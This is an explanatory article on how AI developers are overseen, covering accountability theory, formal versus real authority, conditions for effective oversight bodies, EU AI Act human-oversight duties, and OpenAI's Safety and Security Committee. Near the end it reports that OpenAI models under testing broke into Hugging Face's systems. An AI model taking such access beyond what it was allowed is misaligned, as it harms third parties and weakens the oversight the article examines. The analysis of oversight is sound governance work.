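# Legitimacy, transparency and accountability in AI oversight: who has authority to decide, and how others verify compliance

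## What do legitimacy, transparency and accountability mean in AI oversight?

AI oversight is how people other than the builders of an AI system find out what it does, influence decisions about it, and hold the builders to account when something goes wrong. For the most capable systems, it combines company policy, private contracts with outside testers, and a small but growing body of law. Much of the disagreement about oversight depends on what people mean by a few words, such as legitimacy, transparency and accountability. People use these words almost interchangeably in everyday speech, but political theorists, economists and auditors distinguish between them.

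Suppose a company must decide whether to release a new AI model. Internal tests suggest that the model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks better than any earlier one. The safety team wants another month of testing, but the sales team has already given customers a date. Legitimacy is about who decides and what gives them the right to do so. Transparency is about whether anyone outside the company can check the test results. Accountability is about who has to answer for the release if the model later helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers.

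In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that power over AI is currently split among groups with no structure connecting them. Companies build and decide, independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. A release may also follow hundreds of earlier decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, so a body with authority only over the release may have little left to decide.

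### The vocabulary of a model release

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, though the exact definition varies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. California's SB 53 (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA policy database, instead covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can check before training begins whether a model will exceed SB 53's computing threshold, but that fixed number will go out of date, while the first definition adjusts as the best models improve.

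A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic describes as voluntary. Such frameworks are now only partly voluntary, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, although each company still chooses most of what goes in.

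The capability thresholds in these documents are levels of ability, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. A system card is a document describing a model's properties and risks, which the developer usually publishes on the day of release. Anthropic also writes risk reports, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, go further than system cards because they include the company's reasons for going ahead.

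Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, for instance to write software or run experiments, whether or not outsiders also have access. It matters because a dangerous model can do harm without being released, and because different rules apply. California's SB 53 uses "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties, so a developer does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. A large developer must, however, regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

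Some developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' financial interests.

### Accountability as a relationship

Most writers on AI accountability now borrow their definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed,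 whereas citizens now expect those in power to give an account to them.

This meaning is narrower than the common one, in which an "accountable" company is a conscientious one. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls the common meaning "accountability as a virtue" and the narrow one "accountability as a mechanism". The narrow meaning is more useful for oversight because one can check whether each stage of the relationship exists between any given company and forum. The release decision shows how each stage can be missing.

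The first stage of accountability is information. Suppose management sees the worrying result on network attacks, leaves it out of the system card and tells nobody. Even a regulator with full power to investigate and fine the company would have no reason to investigate. The obligation to disclose matters as much as the content, because a company that can choose what it discloses is issuing publicity, which Bovens expressly excludes from accountability.

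The next part of accountability is questioning. Suppose instead that the company publishes the result in full, on page 140 of a 200-page document. A university researcher writes to ask why management refused the safety team its extra month. The company doesn't reply, and nobody has a right to an answer. The information is public, but it hasn't reached a forum that can question the company about it.

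The last part of accountability is consequences. An outside evaluator reads the results, spends a week questioning the safety team and concludes that the release would break the company's own framework. Management launches on schedule anyway. The evaluator's contract forbids publishing the finding, so no one else learns of it. The company has explained itself to the evaluator, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call answerability, but the evaluator had no power to change the outcome.

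Scholars have disputed whether this last stage belongs in the definition, since some regard reporting, justification and debate as enough. Bovens includes it because the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes them, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The term "consequences" is deliberately broad, covering fines and criminal penalties as well as a forced resignation, a ruined reputation or a veto. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can often only expose a failure and leave parliament to apply pressure. If the evaluator in the example could publish, and a large customer cancelled its contract as a result, that would be a thin form of accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) adds that a forum may impose sanctions for how an actor gave its account as well as for what the account contained. A company that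 stonewalls could thus face a penalty even if its release proved harmless.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied the three stages to existing arrangements, including COMPAS and the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI. COMPAS is a statistical tool that some US courts consult when sentencing, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost rated its accountability "strained". Trade-secret claims block information about it, no structured forum makes the developer justify its errors, and consequences are inconsistent, although several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn such tools. Rost rated the FDA regime "strong". Its reviewers see evidence before a device goes on sale, advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and the agency can withdraw a device's authorisation. These are one analyst's ratings, but COMPAS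 is simple enough for anyone with statistical training to audit, so the difference between the two cases owes more to the institutions than to the technology.

The definition also rules out an AI system as the actor. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, point out that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, or make it feel remorse. Answerability is a status, like that of a company director, that institutions give to those they expect to explain their actions and bear the consequences. The possible actors are therefore the people and organisations that design, develop and use the system. When there are many contributors, it can be hard to tell which of them should answer for what the system does, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

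Accountability looks backwards, as Bovens stresses, whereas control includes orders, rules and approvals that come before the act. The two overlap, because managers who expect tough questioning later may behave better now. But Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if somebody can prevent or constrain it beforehand. For example, a developer that makes a model's internal parameters public cannot recall the copies, even if it is later fined.

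### Publishing a claim and verifying it

Transparency means making information available to outsiders, whether or not they can check it. Bovens treats it as a precondition of accountability rather than a form of it, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will scrutinise it.

Verification is a separate step, which Brundage and colleagues define as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. If a system card reports that a new model failed nine out of ten network attack tests, readers know only what the company reports. To verify the claim, someone would have to inspect the records or rerun the tests on the same version of the model, and find out whether the company ran other tests that it left out. Public documents rarely allow this because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, they seldom give the precise conditions of a test or reveal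 whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the missing detail is rightly confidential because it would help an attacker, so companies cannot fully solve this problem by publishing more.

California's SB 53 shows that legislators can require disclosure without requiring independent audits. Large frontier developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement when they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. As a result, false statements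 can be punished if they are discovered, but the law doesn't require an independent auditor to check for them.

### The power to decide and the right to decide

Suppose an AI company's rules let its board of directors veto any release. The board then has formal authority, the right to decide. But if it receives a short summary the evening before launch, written by the managers who want to launch, it will probably approve. The managers then have real authority, which is effective control over the decision. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) introduced this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* and traced the gap between the two to who holds the information.

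GovAI reports that when Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk (the risk its model adds to what already exists), the company requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's financial interests. This gives both bodies formal authority, but their real authority depends on what their members know, how long they have to decide, and what happens to them if they refuse.

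Legitimacy concerns whether whoever made a decision had the right to make it. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A poll showing that most citizens are content to leave release decisions to AI companies would establish the companies' sociological legitimacy, but not their right to make those decisions. Conversely, a regulator can have a sound claim to decide and still be very unpopular.

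Buchanan and Keohane think belief in an institution's right to rule matters, since institutions that depend on cooperation work badly without it, but they argue that the right itself has to rest on something else. When an institution has that right, people have a reason to go along with its decisions, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they think the decisions are mistaken. Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies that issue rules, such as the World Trade Organization. An AI developer issues few rules to the public, but its choices create risks for people who never agreed to them, and the same two senses of legitimacy apply. Theories differ on what could confer the right. Accountability alone does not, because a company could answer every question and pay every fine for a decision it had no right to make.

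### Who can know, decide and impose

An AI company must answer to several forums at once. Bovens classifies these as political, legal, administrative, professional and social, each with its own standards, and calls the difficulty of answering to all of them the problem of many eyes. A court asks whether the release broke the law, an evaluator asks whether the tests support the company's claims, and a voter asks whether the risk was worth taking. The table gives each party's usual position, which varies with contracts and national laws.

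| Party | Can know | Can decide | Can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Almost everything the company knows | Training, internal use and release | Delays, new safeguards, dismissals |
| Board | What management reports and what it thinks to ask for | Matters that law, charter or policy reserve to it | Removal of the chief executive |
| Outside evaluator | What its contract opens to it | Its own findings, and sometimes whether to publish them | Criticism, rarely more |
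| Regulator | What the law obliges companies to report, or lets it demand | Whether to investigate or enforce | Whatever its statute allows, from warnings to fines or bans |
| Court | The evidence that the parties bring | Whether someone broke the law or owes compensation | Penalties, damages, orders to act or stop |
| Employee | Their own work and what colleagues share | Seldom anything about release | An internal objection, a report to the authorities, a resignation |
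| Affected public | What companies, journalists and officials publish | How to vote and what to buy | Political pressure, lost custom, sometimes a lawsuit |

SB 53 gives the power to receive incident reports and the power to seek penalties to different offices. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office cannot fine anyone. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

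Employees know far more than either office, and the law protects staff who work on the risk of such incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a substantial danger. Companies also have internal reporting routes. Anthropic lists three, including an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its safety framework.

The public bears the risk but has the least information. Anyone in California may report an incident, but incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislature reasoned that disclosing them could endanger public safety or hamper the response. From 2027, the Office will instead produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

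## When does an oversight role carry real power to decide?

Many companies and public agencies have appointed someone to oversee their AI systems, but the title alone gives that person little power to refuse anything. *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025) cites an Australian survey in which 77% of organisations rated themselves capable of building AI responsibly, but only 25% had clearly assigned responsibility for it. The paper warns that oversight bodies without proper powers risk becoming symbolic.

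An oversight role's real authority depends on seven conditions, and a role that lacks just one of them can fail. The conditions apply both to a committee that reviews new models, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and to a bank employee who checks an AI system's advice on loans.

### Seven conditions of real authority

Suppose the company with the network-attacking model has a safety committee of five people. The committee needs a written mandate that lists the decisions it may make and when staff must bring them to it. Without one, management can argue that any awkward decision is outside the committee's job. The mandate should also cover changes made after approval. In *Board Oversight of AI* (2026), Erpenbach notes that a supplier's routine update can alter how a system behaves without triggering a new review, because the paperwork still refers to the original approval. Erpenbach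 recommends treating important updates as events that may reopen that approval.

The committee also needs the right to block a release. If it can only advise, management can launch despite its objections. The voting rule matters too. If all five members must agree to stop a release, management needs only one ally among them, whereas one doubtful member can hold up a release that requires unanimous approval.

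A committee that sees only management's summary can judge whether it is well argued, but not whether it is true. Some of the committee's information must therefore reach it without passing through the people who want approval. Members should be able to read the original test results, question the staff who ran the tests and order new tests.

Access to information is of little use without the expertise and staff to interpret it. If an oversight body's five part-time members receive 2,000 pages of test logs, they will probably ask management to explain them, which puts management back in control of the information. A heavy workload has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior who supervises more subordinates learns less about what each is doing.

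Even an expert committee needs enough time to review a decision. Aghion and Tirole find that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely a superior is to approve it after a cursory check. Their example is company directors, who usually have to approve the annual report if they get involved only when the documents arrive. They also suggest that a manager whose project would fare badly under scrutiny may gain by proposing it late, although the delay may look suspicious. A committee that joins while the company is still planning its tests is harder to rush.

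Members of an oversight body need secure tenure, so that the people whose plans they examine cannot easily dismiss them, cut their pay or let their contracts lapse. Otherwise, a member who blocks a release may be gone within a few months, and the others will have learned that they could lose their jobs for doing the same.

The last condition is that nobody can overrule the committee in secret. A company may have good reasons to let its chief executive or board overrule the committee, but if they can do so without telling anyone, they can ignore a veto without consequence. They might also avoid an open conflict by calling the release a "limited preview" that needs no approval. Requiring them to give written reasons to the full board, or to notify a regulator, would give somebody else the chance to object.

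### Why an uninformed overseer follows the proposal

Aghion and Tirole's model explains why a committee with a veto may still approve almost everything. In the model, a superior and a subordinate, here the committee and management, must choose one project from several, or none. At first, neither knows which projects are good. Each can make an effort to find out, which reveals either everything or nothing. The committee succeeds with probability *E* and management with probability *e*.

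If the committee has learned the facts, it picks the project it prefers, whatever management proposes. Otherwise it accepts management's proposal, because picking at random could turn out much worse and management's interests partly overlap with the committee's.

In the simplest version of the model, the overlap is the probability *α* that both sides prefer the same project. The committee gains an amount *B* from its own preferred project and nothing from one that only management prefers. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, its expected gain is:

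*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*

The first part of the sum comes from decisions that the committee understands, and the rest comes from decisions in which it follows management.

Suppose the committee can form its own view in one decision out of five, so *E* is 0.2, and management always has a proposal, so *e* is 1. Out of 100 decisions, the committee itself then decides at most 20. In the rest, it approves management's proposal.

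Even 20 overstates the committee's influence, because the committee and management often agree. If *α* is 0.7, management makes 30 proposals out of 100 that the committee would reject if it knew the facts. On average, the committee catches 6 of them and approves the other 24. Its expected gain is 0.76*B*, compared with 0.70*B* if it never investigated. Strengthening the veto would change none of these figures, but with enough staff to form its own view in 40 decisions, the committee would catch 12 bad proposals on average.

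The calculation assumes that the decisions the committee understands are a random sample, but management may be able to influence which ones they are. Aghion and Tirole therefore also ask when a subordinate would volunteer information that makes the superior's investigation easier. When the committee chooses, management can expect only a fraction *β* of the benefit it would get from its own favourite project. When the committee is uninformed, management gets its favourite with probability *e*. Management therefore gains from helping the committee only if *β* is greater than *e*. In the example, *β* is 0.7 and *e* is 1, so management does better by keeping quiet. This is a reason to give overseers a right to information instead of relying on the people they oversee to volunteer it.

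The model's prediction that an uninformed superior will approve everything assumes that a project only management likes is no worse for the committee than doing nothing. That assumption may not hold for dangerous technology, because a harmful AI release could be much worse than no release. If the committee instead lost 3*B* from each bad proposal it approved, blind approval would have an expected value of 0.7*B* − 0.9*B* = −0.2*B*, and the committee should refuse whatever it cannot check.

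Aghion and Tirole acknowledge this possibility in a footnote. A superior who fears a harmful project can withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out harm. The evidence must be what they call hard information, which the superior can verify on receipt, so management's assurance that the model is safe would not be enough. The approach also works only if withholding approval stops the project.

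### Who pays for delay

A default rule determines what happens if the overseer has not decided. For example, a committee may need 30 days to examine a new model, but management hands over the test results only 10 days before the planned launch.

If the rules bar release until the committee approves, the launch slips by 20 days. The company loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, and customers who would have benefited from the model have to wait. The company therefore has a strong reason to hand over good evidence early, and an equally strong reason to press the committee for a quick approval. That pressure makes members without secure tenure especially vulnerable under this rule.

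If the rules allow release unless the committee stops it, the company can release the model on day 10 while the committee is still investigating. For the next 20 days, the delay puts anyone the model might harm at risk. The company loses nothing by answering questions slowly, and the committee has to build a case against a product that customers are already using.

Stopping a model also becomes more expensive after its release. Aghion and Tirole use the term "contingent delegation" for arrangements in which a subordinate can act without prior approval but the superior can step in later at a high cost. Such a superior intervenes only when the expected loss from doing nothing exceeds the cost of intervening. Suppose withdrawing the model would cost the company and its customers $50 million, and the committee discovers a flaw likely to cause $20 million of damage. Before launch, the committee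 might have insisted on a cheap repair. After launch, if withdrawal is the only remedy and the committee weighs all costs equally, it will leave the model in use.

Prior approval has its own drawbacks. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates put less effort into finding good projects when a superior is more likely to overrule them. Spink and Davis also warn that a single body can become a bottleneck if it has to make every AI decision. Many of the dedicated bodies they describe set approval thresholds according to risk and send only high-risk cases to senior decision-makers or the board. A developer could require prior approval for releases whose harms would be hard to reverse, and let the rest go ahead with the option of stopping them later.

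### Individual overseers and the EU AI Act

The same conditions apply when the overseer is a single employee. For example, a loan officer might review an AI system's recommendations and have the right to reject any of them. If the officer must handle 200 applications in an eight-hour day, each gets less than two and a half minutes. The screen may show little more than a score, and rejecting a recommendation may require a written explanation, while accepting it takes one click. An officer working this way has real authority over very few loans, despite having formal authority over all of them.

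An individual overseer may also be brought in too late. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes an "oversight fallacy" in which a person reviews a system's outputs after others have chosen its goals, data and trade-offs. If a bank has set its system to minimise defaults regardless of the harm to applicants, the loan officer can overturn a few rejections but cannot change the goal.

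The European Union has written some of the conditions into law for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires that people can effectively oversee these systems while they are in use. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

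- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts safely, for example with a stop button

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the law requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to each confirm an identification before the user acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

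Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The wording covers expertise and, at least in principle, the power to intervene. It does not mention time, job security or what happens when a manager reverses the overseer's decision, although "support" could be read to include time and staff.

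These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The postponement was partly due to a lack of technical standards. Standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, by October 2026, when the European Parliament's research service updated its *AI Act* timeline (2025).

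How much the articles achieve will depend on what counts as compliance. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that it satisfies Article 26(2). Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the University of Oxford, said in a 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast that a company can hand an employee two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then tick a box for training. To learn whether the instructions work, the company would have to test how the employee uses them, which Laux concedes is slow and costly.

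The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* also objects that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias, even though the bias stems partly from a system's design and the setting in which people use it. A warning about over-reliance would do little to help the loan officer with 200 applications to clear.

### What happens when people oversee AI

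Policymakers relied on human overseers for years before the AI Act. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and compared what they expect of people with research on how people perform. Green concluded that people cannot carry out the oversight these policies require, and that the policies let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm. Part of the explanation is that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, as Green later told the *Financial Times* (reported by the University of Michigan's Ford School, 2025). Human review is still becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector policy, from the White House's national framework to state bills, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

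Green's review combined earlier findings, while the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment to test whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment.

The researchers first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The participants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict how well an applicant would do. They then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, who each made 12 choices between two applicants. Of these, 460 worked without AI and 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI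 that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those working alone tended to favour women over men. This gap disappeared among those using the fair AI, while those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

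Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so blind obedience does not explain these results. Most would have earned more by following either AI throughout. They overrode the AI partly to pick the kinds of applicants they already preferred, so the right to override it added their own biases and still left room for the AI's.

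The experiment was artificial in ways that limit what it can show about oversight at work. Payments averaged about €6.00 for human resources staff and €4.40 for bankers, and nobody's career was at stake. Payment also depended on how well the chosen applicant performed or how much the applicant repaid, so the professionals had the power to correct discrimination but no financial reason to do so. That may be realistic, since the 13 participants interviewed afterward described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out.

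### Can better design make oversight work?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these results show what happens when overseers are badly equipped. An organisation could give them more time, better information and clearer instructions. Many decisions also seem to need a person. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable when an application is ambiguous.

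Evidence from recruiting gives this reply some support. In a comparison of human, automated and combined searches for job candidates, human recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. Recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves produced the fairest lists. These recruiters could find their own information, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could only choose between two applicants on a screen. The comparison covers only gender fairness in recruiting, so it cannot show that an overseer would catch a rare and dangerous failure in a frontier model.

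The evidence for committees is weaker. Spink and Davis cite a 2025 industry report in which organisations with an AI governance committee had fewer problems when developing AI systems, but that may be because well-run organisations are more likely to set up such committees.

Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that organisations review overrides for signs of bias, give overseers regular feedback, and encourage them to override only on matters that people judge better than machines. They also suggest monitoring the final outcomes, because a fair AI doesn't guarantee fair decisions. Their experiment did not test these measures. The proposals imply that an overseer with real authority needs oversight too, since the seven conditions give someone the power to decide but do not ensure that they use it well.

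Green's own remedy allows human oversight that works. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight is effective. The public would then review the case democratically, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. Oversight itself would therefore need prior approval, and an agency that had not yet found out whether its overseers could do the job would have to wait.

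### A short test for any oversight role

The questions below work best when asked about the last important decision the overseer faced. Good answers to most of them cannot make up for one very bad answer. For example, an overseer with a veto, a secure job and plenty of time still has little real power to decide if all the information comes from the people who want approval.

1. Which document gives the overseer this decision, and does it cover later changes to the system?
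2. If the overseer had done nothing, would the system have gone ahead?
3. What did the overseer know that the people seeking approval had not chosen to provide?
4. How many hours did the overseer and any staff spend on the decision, and did they have the skills to reach a different conclusion?
5. Who can dismiss the overseer or set their pay, and did that person want the answer to be yes?
6. When did the overseer last refuse something or force a change? A long record of approvals can be innocent, because staff may drop proposals that they expect to fail. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whom people in the organisation try to win over.
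7. If someone had overruled the overseer, who else would have found out, and would they have found out in time to act?

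## Can the safety bodies inside AI companies stop a release?

At OpenAI, a committee of directors has the formal right to halt a model's release, and its chair has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay. At Anthropic, a trust has the right to choose most of the company's directors but has only a limited role in release decisions. Outsiders can only partly assess these powers because neither company has published all the documents that define them.

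### What OpenAI's agreement with California gives its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In October 2025 it moved its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching ones.

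The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. Under the memorandum, the company and the Foundation must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require extra safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Thresholds cover only the dangers people foresaw when setting them. If a model stays below every threshold but behaves strangely in a late test, the committee can halt its release without showing that anyone broke a rule.

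On safety and security issues, OpenAI's company charter requires directors to consider only the mission. They may not consider the cost to shareholders, whereas directors of other public benefit corporations usually balance public purpose and profit. If delaying a release by a month would lose the company $500 million in sales, directors could not use that loss as a reason to launch.

However, the rule does not require directors to choose the safest option. A director could argue in good faith, and on mission grounds, that a medical model should launch now because patients will benefit. The mission is also vague. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar quoted in Fortune (2026), warned that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety because neither organisation's mission explicitly mentions it. But Delaware's attorney general reads the mission as including the safe development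 of AGI.

The committee's chair must be a member of the Foundation's board and cannot be a member of the company's board. The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything the company's board regularly sees, plus anything else it receives about safety and security. Management cannot easily cut off the chair's access to this information, but the chair may not learn of a problem that staff never report to the company's board.

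The company cannot weaken these terms alone. The Foundation must approve any change to the company's mission and any change that would harm the Foundation's Class N shares, which let it appoint the company's directors. The Foundation must also notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission or control. These notice requirements give the attorney general time to object or go to court, but not a veto. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

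### How the committee has used its power

The committee had much less power at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose plans it would review. Altman left the committee later that year. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that the committee had four members and that Kolter thought the agreements with the two states largely confirmed powers it already had. Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

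Kolter addressed this question in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk challenged its turn toward profit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes the trial transcript. Kolter said that twice "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for answers delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

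This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve releases automatically. The informal delays are as informative as the formal ones, because they suggest that a model waits by default until the review is finished.

Kolter did not say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. He also spoke of requests, whereas the memorandum gives the committee authority to require a halt. The lack of pushback might mean that management respects the committee, or equally that the committee has asked only for delays management was willing to accept. Kolter described no case in which management wanted to launch a model and the committee prevented it.

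The power to stop a release also does not prevent harm that a model causes during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were still being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", so the committee could in principle have demanded better safeguards during testing. According to Not For Private Gain, it is not public whether the committee knew of the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the incident.

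California's attorney general has since sued both OpenAI and the Foundation that controls it. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight. As a defendant, the Foundation must now answer for the company it oversees.

### Who sits on the committee and whom they depend on

The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's assessment of the first year under the agreement, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's board means little, since they would be supervising themselves. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on directors'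 duties to each board.

Shareholders can also remove directors from the company's board by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. They cannot use this power to remove Kolter from the Foundation's board, but they could remove a committee member from the company's board if that member served on both boards.

Even directors with no seat at the company lead a charity that gains when the company grows. The Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth some $130 billion at the time, and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee toward speed. The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but the Foundation is one of those stockholders.

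Some directors have more direct ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's board to be independent, but the board itself decides whether a relationship compromises a director's independence.

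In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. About six weeks before the deadline, his appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation.

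Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports that Christiano has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The Foundation cited his independence as a reason for choosing him and said that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance. He remains an adviser to the government's testing centre, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

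The appointment adds expertise and a member who is less likely to defer to management, but it may not give the independent members a majority. If the committee's other three members from November 2025 have stayed, colleagues who also sit on the company's board can outvote Kolter and Christiano. How much that matters depends on the committee's voting rule.

### Staff, scope and the missing annual report

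The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to that oversight, although it had hired people to give out grants. Without such staff, the members depend largely on the company's own account of the evidence.

The memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. Any staff shortage would therefore be due at least as much to the Foundation's own choices as to the company's reluctance.

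OpenAI's leaders seem to divide the work between the company and the Foundation. Taylor testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, and a board can supervise experts without duplicating all their work, but it needs enough help to notice when that work is wrong or incomplete.

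The committee's view also depends on how the company organises its safety staff. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks. It matters to the committee whether someone still combines their findings into a single assessment before each release.

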